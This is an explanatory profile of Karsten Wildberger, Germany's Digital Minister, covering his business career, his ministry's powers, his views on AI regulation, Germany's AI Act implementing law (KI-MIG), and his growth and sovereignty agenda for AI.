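# Karsten Wildberger, Germany's first Digital Minister: his background and his views on AI

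## From chief executive of MediaMarktSaturn to minister

Karsten Wildberger is a German business executive and politician who has served as Federal Minister for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation since 6 May 2025. Chancellor Friedrich Merz created the ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, or BMDS) that day. Its responsibilities include the federal government's computers, broadband, cutting red tape, and applying the European Union's AI Act in Germany. Before becoming minister, Wildberger led Ceconomy, the company behind the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn, and had no experience in politics. He belonged to no party when Merz chose him, and joined Merz's centre-right Christian Democratic Union (CDU) in May 2025. He was still in office on 1 December 2026, the date of an interview in Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub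 durch KI* (2026).

### A career in telecoms, energy and retail

Wildberger was born in Gießen in 1969. He studied physics in Munich and Aachen, then wrote a doctorate at RWTH Aachen and the Jülich Research Centre. The Bundesregierung's official biography, *Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, dates the doctorate to 1995–97. In his computational research, he developed methods for calculating the properties of layered metals and worked on giant magnetoresistance, a large change in a material's electrical resistance under a magnetic field.

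In 1998 he joined the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, and in 2000 he completed an MBA at the business school INSEAD. From 2003 he worked for Deutsche Telekom, where he held posts in sales and finance in Britain and ran sales channels for T-Mobile Germany, which had 29 million customers. He moved to Vodafone in 2006, and in Romania he was its chief commercial officer, chief financial officer and, for a time, interim chief executive. He returned to Boston Consulting as a partner in 2011.

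Official accounts differ on his next job, at the Australian telecoms company Telstra. His ministry's profile, BMDS's *Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, lists him as a "Non-executive Director" from 2012 to 2016, which would mean he oversaw the company from outside. The federal government's biography has "Member of the Board". Telstra's announcements from those years describe a full-time manager. The company hired him as Group Managing Director, Consumer, starting on 2 January 2013. In October 2015 it promoted him to Group Executive Retail, a post that reported to the chief executive and covered consumer and business customers, products and the digital unit. He resigned two months later. The only directorships that Telstra (2015) mentioned on his departure were at the Telstra Foundation and Telstra Ventures. Telstra's version is more reliable because it dates from the time and gives exact titles. The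 "board" label may be a loose translation, since a German company's *Vorstand*, or management board, consists of full-time executives.

Wildberger sat on the management board of the energy company E.ON from 2016 to 2021. IPPJournal's *E.ON and Uniper leadership teams complete* lists his first duties there as innovation management, product development and renewables. He later ran the company's IT and its customer business, which had some 50 million customers in 15 markets. His work already involved AI, and in 2019 he and Juan Bernabé-Moreno published a conference paper on making AI systems easier for subject-matter experts to understand.

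On 1 August 2021 Wildberger became chief executive of Ceconomy and of its subsidiary MediaMarktSaturn, a group with about 1,000 shops in eleven countries. During his tenure, Ceconomy settled a long governance dispute with the heirs of Erich Kellerhals, a co-founder of MediaMarkt, and the settlement brought the parent company and the retail business under one leadership. In May 2022 he presented a strategy to tie shops and online trade more closely together, and the group moved into new lines of business, such as a marketplace for other sellers and the sale of advertising space. In the business year that ended in September 2023, sales rose but Ceconomy still made a loss. *CEO leaves Ceconomy for job in new Cabinet* (Reul, 2025) quotes Wildberger as saying on his departure that the company was "excellently positioned for the future".

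### The nomination and the party

Before 2025, Wildberger was connected to the CDU through its Economic Council (Wirtschaftsrat), a business association close to the party. heise online's *Government formation* describes him as an honorary member since 2017. By 2025 he was a vice president of the council, which Brandstätter (2025), in *Former retail CEO Karsten Wildberger to be new German digital minister*, calls "an industry lobby group". The council does not require party membership, so he could hold office there for years as an independent. He had said little in public about politics, but at one council event before the February 2025 election he asked for more courage in long-term innovation and cited Mark Zuckerberg's investment in virtual reality as an example.

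The nomination became public at 9.06 on the morning of 28 April 2025, when CECONOMY announced in a stock-exchange notice, *Withdrawal of CEO Dr. Karsten Wildberger* (2025), that its chief executive wished to leave on 5 May to accept Merz's offer of a cabinet post. Merz presented the rest of his CDU ministers the same day. Berlin had expected a digital ministry, but the choice of Wildberger was a surprise. Lena-Sophie Müller, who heads Initiative D21, a network that works with business and government on the digital society, told Deutsche Welle that she had telephoned around her contacts and "nobody really knew him". DW's *Is Karsten Wildberger really Germany's Elon Musk?* (2025), published on 14 May, includes that interview and reports that he had joined the CDU the week before, around the time he entered the government. To make up for his inexperience, Merz gave him two deputies who knew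 parliament well: Thomas Jarzombek, a long-standing digital and research specialist, and Philipp Amthor, whose field was home affairs.

Wildberger is Germany's first digital minister only in the sense that he is the first to head a federal digital ministry separate from transport. Volker Wissing held the digital portfolio in the previous government as head of a joint Ministry for Digital and Transport. According to the transport ministry (BMV), Wissing handed over the joint ministry in May 2025 to Patrick Schnieder, who took transport, and Wildberger, who took digital affairs. Wildberger's ministry also has powers that Wissing never held.

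### What the ministry took over

Merz set out those powers in a decree of 6 May, the *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). Five ministries and the Chancellery had to give up some of their responsibilities.

| Previous holder | Main powers that moved to the BMDS | What the decree held back |
|---|---|---|
| Chancellery | Basic questions of digital policy; strategic foresight; behavioural science in policymaking | None named |
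| Interior | Digital administration; federal IT and networks; general IT procurement; cybersecurity within the federal administration | Passports, identity cards and identity management; the security agencies' requirements for networks |
| Transport | Digital and data policy; digital infrastructure | None named |
| Economy | Cutting bureaucracy; law on the use of data; digital economy; digital sovereignty | Post |
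| Finance | The federal IT centre (ITZBund); the sovereign cloud | The centre's work for the tax administration |
| Justice | The office for reducing bureaucracy; responsibility for the National Regulatory Control Council, which checks the costs of new laws; the lead on the AI Act | None named |

The decree also gave Wildberger a power that no digital minister had held before, by requiring other ministries to get the BMDS's consent for all significant IT spending in the direct federal administration. In Germany, only the Finance Ministry normally has such control over other ministries' budgets. There are large exceptions, however: defence, the Interior Ministry's police and security work, the foreign intelligence service and the tax administration. Müller noted that Wildberger can stop a purchase but cannot tell another minister to buy something else, because the constitution leaves each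 ministry in charge of its own affairs.

Other ministries were given or kept responsibility for much of digital policy. The cybersecurity agency BSI remained under the Interior Ministry, according to GUTcert's *Neues Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Staatsmodernisierung (BMDS)*. More important for AI, the research ministry under Dorothee Bär received responsibility for the development of digital technologies, the government's High-Tech Agenda, the innovation agency SPRIND and the "gigafactories", the very large computing centres that the EU wants for training AI. Katherina Reiche's Economy Ministry kept competition and procurement law and a large say over data centres. Wildberger therefore speaks for the government on AI without controlling much of the funding and infrastructure behind it.

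Even where the decree favoured him, he had to bargain. Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil, of the centre-left Social Democrats (SPD), made clear from the start the limits of Wildberger's authority over the federal IT centre, and the two ministers eventually reached an agreement. heise online's *Missing Link*, an assessment of the ministry's first year, calls the episode "a crash course in political power practice". Below the federal level his powers are weaker still, since the 16 states and the local authorities run most of the offices that citizens deal with. "He cannot tell them what to do," said Müller, who saw building alliances with the states as one of his main tasks.

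### The AI Act in outline

The EU's AI Act, which Wildberger took over from the Justice Ministry, entered into force in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour. Makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must manage risks, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, deepfakes must be labelled, and most other software faces few or no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Under the original timetable, the bans applied from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, most of the rest from August 2026, and the duties for high-risk AI inside already regulated products from August 2027. An EU amending law has since postponed some of these dates. The European Commission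 supervises general-purpose models, but member states had to name authorities to enforce most of the other rules by 2 August 2025, less than three months after Wildberger took office.

That made choosing a German supervisor one of his first legal tasks, as Kroet expected at the time in *Merz’s government decree gives German digital ministry extensive powers*. A week into the job, Wildberger had already told the Economic Council of an "urgent need for action" to make the AI rules friendlier to innovation, according to heise online's *New Digital Minister*.

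### Hopes and doubts about an outsider

Business associations mostly welcomed the appointment. Sven Knapp of the broadband association BREKO praised Wildberger's knowledge of telecoms and, in BREKO's *New Digital Minister Wildberger* (2025), called the choice of a manager a sign of the new government's "courage and willingness to change". On the day of the nomination, Ralf Wintergerst, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, said the job was to make Germany "digitally sovereign" in its economy, state and society (Bitkom, 2025). Kroet's *Germany’s Merz appoints MediaMarkt chief as new digital minister* reports that Wintergerst also warned that the ministry's design would decide whether it really drove digitisation. After the decree was issued, Bitkom (2025) welcomed the breadth of the ministry's new powers and its separate budget. Dirk Freytag, president of the digital economy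 association BVDW, approved of the new responsibilities but said that data policy, the basis of any digital project, "remains fragmented".

These groups represent companies that the minister would regulate, subsidise or buy from, so their welcome is better evidence of what they hoped for than of his fitness for office. Niklas Potrafke, an economist at the ifo institute in Munich, told Deutsche Welle that former managers in government may shape regulation to suit their old industries because they know they can profit from it after leaving politics. Deutsche Welle answered that Wildberger would be subject to EU rules on data privacy and AI. Those rules are a weak safeguard here, since they govern how people and organisations handle data and AI systems, while Potrafke's concern applies to a minister who helps to rewrite them. Potrafke offered no evidence that Wildberger, who had been in office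 for barely a week, had favoured anyone.

His route into the cabinet was not unusual either. In 1998 the Social Democrat Gerhard Schröder made Werner Müller, a former energy executive, economy minister. Reiche, Wildberger's cabinet colleague at the Economy Ministry, had also worked for E.ON.

Wildberger gave his maiden speech in parliament on 16 May, after which the opposition had its first chance to respond (full text in Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht*, 2025). He introduced himself as a practical man who had once written software. He promised a common IT infrastructure for the state and a digital wallet that would hold everything from identity cards to train tickets, although the Interior Ministry remained responsible for identity cards. Data protection, he said, was a pillar of the digital society but must not become a brake on innovation. Some Green members joined the coalition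 in applauding at the end.

Beatrix von Storch replied for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). She noted that Wildberger was new to politics and to the ministry, and offered support if he delivered faster internet and a more transparent administration. She then attacked the coalition agreement, arguing that its "digital sovereignty" meant the sovereignty of the EU and left no room for Germany to act on its own, and that enforcing the EU's platform laws amounted to censorship. She also objected to the goal of a "digital only" administration, which she said would shut out the 22 per cent of citizens without a smartphone. The SPD's Armand Zorn called out that she had not understood the agreement. Her objection about people without smartphones, and older people without computers, is the most practical of the three. Wildberger's speech had addressed it only in general terms, promising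 that digital services would be simple and accessible to all.

Four months after Wildberger took office, some people in Berlin were betting that he would be the first minister to quit, according to the Financial Times' *Germany’s new deregulation chief vows to be more subtle than Elon Musk*. They questioned whether he could handle coalition politics and 16 state governments while building a ministry from scratch, with about 600 staff he planned to draw entirely from other departments. "I'm not a politician," he told the newspaper, "but I have always been a political person." In the spring of 2026, after his first year, heise online judged that he "has not failed so far" but called failure "anything but impossible", since any of his projects could still go wrong.

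### The comparison with Elon Musk

The title of that interview refers to a comparison with Elon Musk that people had made since Wildberger's first days in office. Musk, also a businessman brought in to make the state more efficient, had led the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut jobs and closed whole programmes under President Donald Trump. Potrafke saw a similarity in the two men's readiness to rethink or dismantle administrative procedures, and considered this the useful part of Musk's example. Wildberger had himself given grounds for the comparison. At the Economic Council on 13 May, he asked whether two laws could be abolished for every new one, and named two candidates: the supply chain law, which is meant to protect human rights at companies' foreign suppliers, and the law on climate-friendly heating.

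The differences between Wildberger and Musk are greater, in position as much as in temperament. Musk stood outside the regular government and could ignore the compromises of daily administration. Wildberger is a cabinet minister in a coalition with the SPD, and has no power to dismiss another ministry's staff or close its programmes. He himself stressed the difference in method, telling the Financial Times that "in a professional toolkit there isn't just one chainsaw or a massive sledgehammer" and that the tools ranged "from a screwdriver to a small hammer". But he argued in the same interview that civil service job cuts were inevitable, because an ageing country would not find the people to fill the posts and because the state had to save money.

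## Regulating AI: his case for fewer rules and the law he brought in

Wildberger mainly objects that Europe regulates AI too early. He argues that young companies face many rules before they have anything to sell, so some products are never built and others find their first buyers abroad. Countries where companies can start faster then set the standards, and Europe ends up buying systems designed around other values. "If we regulate away every risk in advance, standards will be set elsewhere," he told the Bundestag on 20 March 2026. The strongest form of his argument is that strict early rules defeat their own purpose, because a continent that builds no AI has little say over how AI treats its citizens.

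His evidence is weaker than his argument. He opened that speech, *zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (Wildberger, 2026), with the example of a young founder from Munich whose AI makes production up to 20 per cent more efficient. He said her first customer was an American company because the legal framework there was quicker and implementation easier. He did not name her, and the AI Act can hardly have been the main obstacle, because its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply and software that speeds up a factory normally falls outside them. In a September 2025 interview, reported in heise online's *Federal Digital Minister*, he gave the more concrete example of German medical researchers who fly to the United States to train algorithms on German data, and said, "That can't be true." His complaint there is more about data protection than the AI Act.

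He also objects to regulating development itself. If rules stop a product from ever being created, he told the broadcaster ntv, "that is impossible", according to osna.fm's *German Minister Calls for Tech Freedom, Warning Against Premature AI Regulation*. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A start-up that plans to sell a high-risk system must still prepare for the Act's duties while it builds the product, though most other companies don't face this early burden.

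### What he asked for in Brussels

In May 2025 Wildberger told the Economic Council that AI rules, like data protection, must not hold back innovation. heise online also reported his view that Germans had often focused on the risks of AI first, and that a country manages those risks best by mastering the technology.

By 27 May, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025), Wildberger wanted more time for companies to apply the Act and considered some of its provisions already outdated. On 6 June, at a meeting of EU telecoms ministers in Luxembourg, he told Table.Media and others that Germany was "very open" to later deadlines because the technical standards were not ready. The Act sets its requirements in general terms, for instance that a high-risk system must be accurate and secure, and engineers rely on the standards for the details. Without them, even a willing company cannot be sure that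 it complies. This is his best argument for a delay, but it does not justify dropping the requirements once the standards exist.

In September he said he wanted to use an EU law planned for the autumn to simplify the rules themselves. Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2025) reports that he went to Brussels the following month to discuss an ambitious "digital omnibus", a package amending several digital laws at once, with Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Michael McGrath. In March 2026 he told the Bundestag that Germany was actively involved in negotiating the AI omnibus, the part of the package that amends the AI Act.

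The AI omnibus gave him some of what he wanted. It postponed some of the Act's duties, in line with his demand for more time. The version that EU governments had approved in principle by June 2026 also changed the rules for machinery, an important German industry. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), its digital committee's report on the German law, explains that machines move off the list of products to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. Instead, the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation. Machine builders therefore gain time and deal mainly with a law they already know.

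The bans, the high-risk category and the transparency duties all remain, so the omnibus corrected the Act without replacing it. Wildberger's influence on the result is hard to measure, because an extension already looked increasingly likely when he spoke in favour of one in June 2025.

### The rules he would keep

Wildberger does want some regulation of AI. In the ntv interview he insisted on strict safety checks and tests before any AI system goes on sale. He also called two EU platform laws indispensable: the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for dealing with illegal content.

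In the March speech he went further and presented safety as a commercial advantage: "Safety is not a brake. Safety is our moat." He argued that trustworthiness would decide who won business in health care, public administration and industry, and that Germany could lead. That is plausible for a hospital choosing diagnostic software, but only if the hospital can tell which products are trustworthy, which requires tests and agreed standards. Wildberger therefore has a commercial reason to want the AI Act's missing standards finished, as well as a reason to wait for them.

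In the same speech, he said that AI was no ordinary tool because it reasons, plans and acts, and that the values built into it would determine whose interests it served and whose power it strengthened. He concluded that Germany must build AI itself. He then addressed public worries about jobs and about children who leave their thinking to chatbots, but he did not discuss attackers who misuse powerful models or systems that escape human control. The bill before parliament gave him little occasion to do so, since the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. The Greens have since pressed the government on this subject, calling in late October 2026 for stronger state oversight and binding safety requirements for powerful and increasingly autonomous systems, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026).

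### How the KI-MIG became law

While Wildberger lobbied for changes to the AI Act, he also had to implement it. He did so through the KI-MIG (AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act), which names the German authorities that enforce the EU's rules. *Germany's Implementation Act for the EU AI Act* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the ministry's draft as mostly unchanged from one discussed under the previous government. The firm therefore expected only a short consultation.

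The process took longer than that. The ministry's draft (BMDS, 2025) is dated 11 September 2025, and states and associations had until 10 October to comment. The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026 (Gleiss Lutz, *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Bundestag first debated it on 20 March, heard ten experts three days later and passed it on 11 June. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, approved it on 10 July. An attempt to call in the mediation committee, where the two chambers negotiate changes, had failed (Pappelbaum, 2026, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*). The law was published on 28 July (Simmons & Simmons, 2026, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*) and took effect the next day, when the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) announced that it was taking up its new role "effective immediately".

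Germany did not have the national supervisor that the EU's AI Act required until July 2026, almost a year after the August 2025 deadline cited in the government's own bill to the Bundestag. The Act's bans were already in force during that time. Wildberger can fairly blame some of the delay on his short time in office, but his ministry circulated its draft only after the deadline and then took five more months to get a largely inherited text through cabinet. The Greens complained in committee that they had called on the government to act in October 2025. In his March speech, Wildberger said that the bill would give companies legal clarity quickly, and did not mention the missed deadline.

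### Who supervises what

Wildberger promised a law without gold-plating ("Goldrand") and without a new "super-authority" for AI. He largely kept the first promise, because the KI-MIG organises enforcement and leaves companies' duties under the AI Act unchanged. It spreads supervision across existing bodies (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

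| Use of AI | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Anything not listed below, such as hiring software in companies | Federal Network Agency |
| Products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys | The federal or state authority that already checks the product |
| Regulated financial business, such as credit scoring | BaFin, the financial regulator, for the firms it oversees |
| High-risk AI for policing, border control, courts and elections, except in state bodies | An independent chamber within the Federal Network Agency |
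| Public bodies of the states, including their police | Authorities that each state chooses |
| Journalism and advertising by media companies | Authorities that each state chooses, with separate rules for Deutsche Welle |
| Federal tax administration | Federal Network Agency, which needs the Finance Ministry's agreement to enforce the rules |

A coordination and competence centre at the Federal Network Agency is meant to coordinate the other authorities' work and get them to answer common legal questions in the same way. It gives them expert help when they ask for it, but it cannot overrule a state authority. It also has to involve business, trade unions, researchers and civil society.

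The agency must also run at least one test environment (*Reallabor*), in which companies can try out AI systems under official guidance before selling them. *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), by the AI industry association KI Bundesverband, describes this as the main chance for small firms without legal departments to test their products lawfully under real conditions, including with personal data. The AI Act gives small companies and start-ups priority access, and the German law adds universities, research institutes and their spin-offs. Companies may also test high-risk systems outside such an environment if the responsible authority approves their plan. The plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days.

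Citizens can send complaints about any breach of the AI Act to a central office at the agency. The office forwards each complaint to the responsible authority and tells the complainant which authority that is. The Greens wanted binding deadlines for handling complaints, but the committee rejected their motion.

### The dispute over centralisation

The most common criticism Wildberger heard was that this structure has too many parts. When he presented the bill in February 2026, academics and industry warned of friction and inconsistent enforcement, according to Table.Media's *AI oversight in Germany* (2026). Kilian (2026), who spoke for the KI Bundesverband at the expert hearing, welcomed the choice of the Federal Network Agency but argued that effective enforcement needs equally close supervision everywhere. The association objected most to the separate supervisors for state bodies. The chambers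 of commerce instead criticized the bill as more concerned with administration than with innovation, and so at odds with the ministry's own guiding principles (DIHK, 2026). They proposed writing those principles into the law, but parliament did not do so.

The Bundesrat raised the most detailed challenge. It wanted the Federal Network Agency to also supervise AI in regulated products, and asked for an option to transfer supervision of state bodies to the agency by treaty. It pointed out that a reform agenda agreed with the state premiers in December 2025 had listed the AI Act as a task suitable for pooling. The states also had money at stake, because the government estimated their yearly costs at about €33 million and refused to reimburse them.

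Wildberger answered in March that centralising "must also be measured against constitutional law" and that not everything that sounds simple is right. In its written reply, published in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), the government saw serious obstacles to a federal agency supervising state bodies or taking binding decisions for state authorities, because Germany's constitution bars federal and state authorities from mixing their administrations. For AI in products, its reasons were practical rather than constitutional. It argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the medical device or machine that contains it, and that companies wanted to keep the authorities they already knew. The AI Act would have allowed the government to choose differently for these products.

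The practical argument is more convincing for some companies than for others. A maker of medical devices benefits from having one authority for the whole product, but a bank still has two, because BaFin supervises the AI that scores its borrowers and the Federal Network Agency supervises the AI that selects its staff. The Bundesrat wanted BaFin to cover both. The government refused because BaFin would have had to build up expertise outside financial markets, and it expected the authorities to resolve borderline cases quickly. A software company that sells to banks, hospitals and several states may have to deal with many supervisors, and the government conceded in its reply that differing assessments could create legal uncertainty.

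Parliament did not centralise supervision beyond Wildberger's bill. The digital committee left the sectoral and state supervisors in place, and the final law contains no option for a treaty. The only change that favoured the agency in the division of powers was a clarification that it supervises AI used by certain licensed intermediaries, such as insurance brokers. The other changes aimed at better coordination:

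- a federal-state committee on AI, which the coordination centre can set up
- training and non-binding testing recommendations from the centre, on its own initiative
- a first evaluation of the structure within 18 months, ahead of the one after three years that the government had planned.

Parliament also added a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, which the AI Act requires. In an accompanying resolution, the coalition parties asked the government to keep pursuing a "one-stop shop" within the federal system.

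Some reactions nevertheless make the law sound more centralised than it is. ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) announced a central supervisor after the Bundestag vote. In July, *KI-MIG* by the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed the "bundling" of supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur. The agency is the default supervisor and the central point of contact, but it already had both roles in the September 2025 draft. In committee, the far-right AfD called the same law a bloated bureaucracy, with 43 new posts at the agency, €49 million in extra yearly costs and responsibility split among six federal and 16 state authorities.

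### Whether citizens lose protection

Critics on the left worry more about the authorities' independence than about how many there are. Wildberger's general reply to fears of weaker protection is that privacy is "sacrosanct" to him, and that the existing rules are too complex and fail to protect people anyway. That could justify simplifying the rules while keeping their substance, but each change needs to be assessed separately.

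The hardest case in the KI-MIG is who supervises AI used by the police, border control and the courts. Germany's data protection authorities argued that the AI Act had already given them that job. The ministry chose the Federal Network Agency instead. According to Simmons & Simmons, its unofficial explanation was that pooling powers there would favour innovation and limit bureaucracy. The Bundesrat warned that the arrangement might breach EU law. The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the new chamber met the requirements.

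By law the chamber acts independently and takes no instructions, but its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents. The Left party abstained because it doubted that people who also run the agency could satisfy the AI Act. The Greens voted against the bill, partly because they found supervision too weak and short of resources. The law requires supervisors to involve the data protection authorities wherever their field is affected, but those authorities don't make the decision.

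The law also treats public bodies more leniently than companies. Supervisors cannot fine public bodies for breaking the AI Act. If the Federal Network Agency suspects a breach in the federal tax administration, it must agree with the Finance Ministry on what to do. If they cannot agree within the time the agency sets, the ministry takes over the case and supervises its own tax authorities. The government's bill already contained this rule, and parliament extended the need for the ministry's agreement to a public-sector pension fund.

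## Growth, jobs and sovereignty: his economic case for AI

Wildberger's complaint about early regulation rests on an economic argument. In a speech to the Bundestag on 7 May 2026, which the government published as *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, he said that Germany had looked on for 30 years while others built the internet, the cloud and the platform economy, and that AI offered a new chance, "perhaps the last", to catch up with the best. He had already told parliament in July 2025 that AI was the key to future growth (Bundesregierung, 2025).

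He made the case at greater length on 20 April 2026 at the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, in a speech published under the same title. He argued that Germany's problem is scaling, not innovation. Germany ranks second in the world for European patent applications, with about 24,500 in a year, and founders started almost 3,600 companies there in 2025, nearly a third of them based on AI. Yet few of these inventions grow into world market leaders. He said the value of the US stock market had almost tripled in ten years to nearly $70 trillion, while Germany's had grown only from about €1.8 trillion to €2 trillion. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the two economies, because many large German companies are not publicly traded, but it supports his narrower point that Germany has produced few new very large companies.

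His optimism is harder to follow because, in the same speech, he counted AI among the technologies Germany had already missed out on, along with software, chips and the cloud. His answer was that AI lets a country skip stages of development, but he did not explain how that helps Germany catch up with competitors who use the same technology.

On the website of his ministry, the BMDS, Wildberger calls AI a great engine of growth, "but only for those who build it, not just buy it". His own examples show that this overstates the case. In Hannover he spoke of tenfold efficiency gains in software development and of models that predict when a machine will fail. A company can get both from software it has bought. However, it will not receive the supplier's profit, on which the German state will collect little tax, and it can do little if the supplier raises its prices or withdraws the product. Building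 AI therefore matters more for who gets the profits and who has control than for whether the economy grows.

### Computing power and European models

The most concrete part of his programme is the data-centre strategy that the cabinet adopted on 18 March 2026. It aims to double the capacity of Germany's data centres by 2030, from three to six gigawatts, and to quadruple the part used for AI and high-performance computing. According to dasTECHNO's *Digital-Gipfel 2026* (2026), the strategy has 28 measures on faster grid connections, the use of waste heat, quicker permits, and more cloud and AI capacity under European control. All of them are due to start by about March 2027. Wildberger repeated the targets in November without announcing new subsidies or dates for particular sites.

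The targets cover data centres in Germany, whoever owns them. In Hannover he praised the one that the Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, is building near Lübbenau. He also praised an "AI factory" in Munich that Deutsche Telekom built with the American chip maker Nvidia. According to dasTECHNO, China's Alibaba Cloud is expanding its German data centres too. All three projects give German companies more computing power nearby, but only the Schwarz Group's is a purely German investment.

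He also wants a sovereign cloud as the basis for the state's own work, and European AI models. news.osna.fm's *Wildberger Calls for Self-Sustained European AI Powerhouse Model* reports an interview with Handelsblatt in which he backed a European "frontier model", one that competes with the most capable in the world. He said it should pay its own way rather than depend permanently on state money, but he did not rule out public help with computing power at the start, which he would justify on grounds of national security. He also wants the state to buy AI models as an "anchor customer", so that suppliers can count on some demand. This is probably the most useful thing a digital minister can offer, since he has a say over federal IT spending but little money for research.

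His idea of sovereignty leaves room for foreign technology. In March 2026 he described the aim as developing, providing and safely using digital technology on Germany's own terms (Bundesregierung, 2026). In the interview of 1 December he said that sovereignty did not exclude partnership with the United States. He argued that Germany should build secure systems in which it controls its own data, and also promote key European technologies: "It is an 'and', not an 'either-or'," he told the news agency dpa.

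Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary for the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, is more critical of the same policy. He sees a "dual strategy" in which American models serve as a bridge until Germany has its own, and considers it a retreat from the independence that Merz and French President Emmanuel Macron had called for a year earlier. Using American models in the meantime is reasonable, because German companies would lose years waiting for a European model of equal quality, but the danger is that they never stop relying on them. Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an association of open-source companies, points out that suppliers have built AI models deep into office programs, platforms and operating systems, and customers who have organised their work around those products will find it hard to switch.

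### Aleph Alpha and Cohere

Wildberger's showcase for European AI is the merger of Aleph Alpha, a German AI start-up, with Cohere of Canada. In his May speech he said the two were becoming a "German-Canadian AI champion" worth about $20 billion, with the Schwarz Group as "sovereign infrastructure partner", and called this industrial policy that delivers.

Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, an article for the Catholic news agency KNA, instead describes the deal as Cohere buying Aleph Alpha. If that is right, a Canadian company makes the decisions about the models. Neither she nor Wildberger gives ownership shares, so it is unclear how much influence German investors have. The valuation doesn't show this either, because it covers the whole company and not just the German part. The Schwarz Group's role as infrastructure partner does not in itself give it a vote on what Cohere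 develops.

The merger can still reduce Germany's dependence on the United States. A German authority that wants to avoid American suppliers gains a bigger alternative and can run it in German data centres. But the authority then depends on a Canadian supplier. Menhard describes Cohere as a closed-source company, meaning it does not release its software for others to inspect and change. If Cohere changed its terms or discontinued a product, its German customers could not simply continue developing the model themselves.

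Horstmann argues that only open-source models and applications give users full control. They would solve that problem, but somebody would still have to pay for the next model, and Germany would have no guarantee that it would appear. Wildberger said in the same speech that Germany would have no sovereignty without models of its own. A Canadian takeover of one of the country's best-known AI developers fails that stricter test, though it fits his later "and, not either-or" much better.

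### The goal of an "AI country" and the digital summit

At its digital summit in Berlin on 2 and 3 November 2026, the government combined these plans into a single goal of making Germany an "AI country" by 2030, as Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026) put it. "We are still too slow," Wildberger said at the opening. "We underestimate what is coming."

On the first day the government published a 39-page report by a task force under Markus Richter, a state secretary in Wildberger's ministry. The blogger Christian Grams, in Grams IT's *KI-Nation 2030* (2026), lists some of its targets for 2030:

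- At least 80 per cent of large companies and 55 per cent of small and medium-sized ones use AI.
- At least 80 per cent of the population uses AI in everyday life.
- At least 10 per cent of economic output is based on AI.
- A new data centre takes no more than two and a half years from application to operation.
- Germany has a part in at least three European laboratories that develop frontier models.

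This list is surprising from a minister who tells Germans to build AI and not just buy it. The first two targets measure use, so a company that gives its staff an American chatbot counts towards them as much as one that trains its own model. Only the last target is directly about building frontier AI, and its wording, "a part in", is vague.

The larger weakness is the lack of committed funding. According to Grams, the report states that its targets and measures do not commit the government to any spending and do not bind the states or local authorities, although success depends on them. The report also says that private investors put about $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, which Grams calculates is 73 times the $3.9 billion invested in Germany. Leisegang notes that the task force gives Germany at most 18 months to set its course. If the government accepts that deadline, it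 would normally say how much it will spend in that time.

The investment gap also raises the question of which AI Germany should try to build. Bergt (2026) reports in *Digitalgipfel*, an article for the newspaper taz, that experts advised against joining a race at all. A press commentary, Mittelstand Cafe's *Nach dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), urged Wildberger to set priorities, such as computing power for mid-sized firms and AI for machinery and robotics. According to Grams, the task force's report similarly favours specialised industrial models, robotics and industrial data. Industrial AI is the more promising route, since German manufacturers have data and customers that American AI companies lack. Wildberger supports it, and spoke of the "thinking factory" at the summit. But he hasn't said how he would divide scarce money between such projects and a European frontier model, which would cost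 far more.

In his speech on the second day, he placed himself in "Team Yes" on AI and the doubters in "Team No", and invited everyone to join Team Yes. According to Menhard, Team No included people who point to risks or ask whether AI does what its makers promise. This division is hard to reconcile with his wish, reported by Euronews the same day, to take people along with him. Someone who asks whether a hospital's software is accurate may still want the hospital to use it, and he himself had told parliament in March that safety would help German AI sell.

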